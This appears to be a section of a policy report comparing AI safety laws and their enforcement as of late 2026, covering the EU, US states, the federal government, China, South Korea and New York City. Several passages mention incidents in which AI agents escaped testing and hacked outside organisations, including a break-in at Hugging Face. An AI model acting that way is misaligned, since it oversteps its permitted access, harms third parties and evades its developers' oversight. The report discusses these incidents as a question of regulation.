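Regulators can also become too close to the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. The danger is considerable in AI because companies have most of the specialists, pay far more than governments and control much of the evidence. Assessors who spend years in a developer's office may come to see its problems as the developer does. Rotating assessors among companies helps, but each new assessor needs time to learn the company's systems. Making assessors wait before they can join a company they assessed reduces the temptation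 to favor a future employer, but it also makes assessors harder to recruit.

Regulatory capture would probably affect model evaluations when the rules are written and risk assessments when they are applied. With a fixed test and pass mark, companies have most to gain by influencing the people who write the rule, because officials have little room to do them favours afterwards. A risk assessment gives officials discretion in every case, so a friendly regulator can accept one optimistic assumption after another. Outsiders would at least have a chance to notice this if the law made the regulator publish its reasons for each approval, including the estimates it accepted and any objections from assessors.

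## What AI laws require and how they have worked

Most AI laws in force in December 2026 require developers to test their models, assess the risks, or both. Few specify a result that would stop a release. When the US government forced two leading models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had not written for that purpose.

### What the EU requires of the largest models

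*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires both model evaluations and risk assessments for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that put these models on the EU market must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not set a pass mark for the evaluations or a limit on acceptable risk.

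A code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies a procedure. Providers may use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts a formal standard, and those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a provider works through these steps:

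1. It identifies the risks, which must include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. It evaluates the model, with elicitation at least as good as likely attackers could manage.
3. It builds a risk model that describes how the model could lead to harm.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words.
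5. It compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and releases the model only if the risk is acceptable.

This is close to the five stages older industries use, and much more specific than Article 55. But each provider writes its own criteria for the last step. The provider must define tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and the code does not set the thresholds. Two companies could therefore follow every step and accept very different amounts of harm. Since the estimate can be in words, a rating like Anthropic's "low" might satisfy the fourth step.

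The code is stricter about how evaluators work. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, far longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so the eight days before OpenAI's monitoring detected the attack on Hugging Face would not count toward it.

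Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may then request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

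The Act lets providers release models without prior approval. A company that follows the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release, but can start selling it before getting a reply. The Commission's power is therefore mainly to intervene after release. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission still had to settle how it would evaluate models and conduct proceedings. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed its draft procedure for adding legal certainty but recommended seven improvements. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

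### The first European investigations

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given it documents about the incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) describes the requests in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has said its first requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

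*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December the European Commission was still studying replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company is still using only for research, development or prototyping. On this reading, Article 55 does not apply to a model until the company releases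 it.

The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, wording that would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. Its 2025 guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. The exemption also should not protect tests of a model that is already on sale. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it uses that phrase for planned trials of a product, which are very different from an accidental escape.

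One compromise would require a provider that sells a model to show that it assessed the risks of developing it, even if the Act does not regulate each experiment. The Commission could then penalise a missing or careless assessment, but not the escape itself. Stanciuc's account suggests that officials are considering something similar, since people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

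If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will be able to require dangerous tests but not to control how safely developers run them, which would be a serious gap given July's incident.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. In most cases they will check their own compliance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. They therefore have no enforcement record yet. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, consolidated to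 27 July 2026, includes the amendments.

### California's law and its lawsuit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework. The developer must explain in it which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of any role outside evaluators played, with each new model.

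The law requires an assessment but prescribes no test, and the developer sets the capability thresholds. The legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but it did not specify how likely such an incident is allowed to be. The definition also leaves out harm that adds up from many small incidents. Estimated harm from AI-assisted ransomware attacks on small firms ranged up to $1.7 billion a year, but no single attack in that estimate would come close to the limit.

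Under SB 53, companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size would hardly deter the developer in the earlier example, which gained €500 million by skipping an assessment. The law does not let the state stop a release.

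In *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defenders of California's SB 53 value the law mainly as a source of evidence for future policy. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose enough for governments to check their claims. This approach comes from the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom requested. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs better evaluation and assessment, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Its writers and advisers know the subject well, but several have since joined organisations with a stake in it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

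The "trust but verify" approach has been weaker on verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, but legislators removed the requirement. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, lists several other AI bills that lost similar clauses. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

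SB 813 is meant to supply those rules. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. Newsom later signed a version that puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of outside assessors. Ramos reports for a local television station that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813's framework is voluntary, so it may improve the supply of good assessors but does not require developers to hire them.

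California's most forceful action so far is the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court that decides this question will in effect review OpenAI's risk assessment after the harm, judging what the company should have expected and done about it. The warning signs that OpenAI missed in May and early July may matter more than any model's test score. The case is only a few weeks old, so it is not yet evidence that lawsuits work as a check.

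### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The final law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

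Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent audit, which California had dropped. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) confirms that neither state requires independent audits. The Illinois auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. It must report any significant departure from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

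The law requires companies to confirm "compliance with their own standards" (NYU Stern, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer with a weak framework could pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that neither expected it to be very burdensome. It is too early to know whether the audits will find much.

In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* defended the three states' emphasis on transparency. It argued that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so the law should first hold developers to their own commitments. That is not a reason for an outside reviewer to ignore the quality of those commitments.

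A provision pending in Massachusetts would address that problem. Outside organisations would evaluate the most capable models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days, whether or not the developer had followed its own guidelines. They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the findings would be public but the state could not use them to halt development.

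Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach. One of its policy heads compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators fear. Such delays are a real drawback, but an evaluation every 120 days need not delay a release much if the developer does not have to wait for the findings.

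The provision may never become law. The state Senate attached it to a $575.4 million economic development bill it passed in July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version has no rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The bill dies if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

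### Tests and discretion in Washington

The US government tests many models before release, but no law specifies what it should do with the results. Under agreements made in May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Carvao reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. This work has been useful, but the agreements are voluntary, so CAISI relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

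In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

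As far as the public record shows, officials decided these cases at their own discretion. They may well have had worrying test results, but they have not published a threshold that anyone could check the decisions against. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose how its framework works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Anthropic had to show to get its models back, or whether a competitor with a similar model would be treated the same way.

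The episode does show that a government with a strong enough legal power can stop a frontier model quickly. At the rate in the earlier example, 19 days off the market would cost a developer about €100 million. Carvao had warned in May that early testing becomes risky without clear standards, deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. The June withdrawal is a good reason to take that warning seriously, even if the decision was correct.

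Several proposals would put federal powers on a firmer basis:

- A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers hire a licensed assessor twice a year. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the assessor would also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the draft in detail.
- Senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.
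- A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

The Senate draft is the closest of these to approval by risk assessment, because the developer would have to justify its precautions and the government could refuse. But "reasonable steps" is as open to interpretation as a general duty to evaluate, so the draft's effect would depend heavily on how the commerce secretary applied it. If the draft overrode the Illinois audits without replacing them, there could be less outside checking than before.

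Anthropic has called for stricter laws than the current ones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high standards. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also require an independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. METR already reviews Anthropic on a voluntary basis, and the proposal would make such reviews a legal requirement for every large developer.

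Choosing the tests for any such law would be difficult. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, finds little agreement even about which risks matter most.

### China and South Korea

China has the clearest example of a mandatory test with a pass mark. Since 2023 companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee explained in 2024 how to do the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The main tests of a model's answers work like this:

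| Test | Minimum question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | The model refuses at most 5% |

The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. The rules leave much less room for interpretation than Article 55. By the end of March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services, so the system can process many applications.

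But the tests mostly cover forbidden content, including political content, as well as discrimination and violations of people's rights. They do not measure whether a model could break into a network. The pass marks would also be far too low for dangerous abilities. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). As Carvao points out, China's system combines safety with political control, but another country could use the same testing method without the political purpose.

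South Korea relies on risk assessments. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. So far the law has worked mainly as guidance. The government can order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and officials promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

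### A narrow test in New York City

The longest record of a mandatory AI audit comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Employers must publish these ratios and tell applicants about the tool.

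The calculation is simple, and anyone with the same data can repeat it. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, as long as it publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also does not measure how well the tool identifies suitable employees, or whether it discriminates by age or disability.

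Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). The study could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an employer with no report might not use such a tool, might believe its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring its duty.

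Enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody tells them an employer is using it, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

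The New York City record is good evidence that a precise test is not enough if companies decide whether it applies to them. This lesson applies less to frontier AI, where a few large developers are easy to identify and a threshold based on computing power or revenue leaves little doubt about who is covered. The city law's lack of a pass mark is more relevant, because the laws in California, New York State and Illinois also let a developer publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

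### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Tests | Risk assessment | Who sets the threshold | Can the authority stop a release? | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Required, with details in the code of practice | Required | The developer | No prior approval, but the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; investigations may follow |
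| California, SB 53 | None prescribed | Required for catastrophic risks | The developer | No | In force since January 2026; separate lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack |
| New York, RAISE Act | None prescribed | Required in a published framework | The developer | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None prescribed | Required, with a yearly compliance audit | The developer | No | Signed in July 2026 |
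| Massachusetts (pending) | Outside evaluations every 120 days | Part of those evaluations | The bill defines a catastrophe | No | Stuck in negotiations; expires on 5 January 2027 |
| US federal government | Voluntary, by CAISI | None required by a general law | No published threshold | Yes in practice, through export controls | More than 40 evaluations by May; two Anthropic models withdrawn for 19 days |
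| China | Required, with pass marks | Required before registration | The state | Yes | 346 services registered by March 2025 |
| South Korea | None prescribed | Required | The developer | The government can order corrections | Grace period for fines |
| New York City, hiring tools | Yearly bias audit | None | Nobody | Only if there is no audit | 18 audit reports found among 391 employers |
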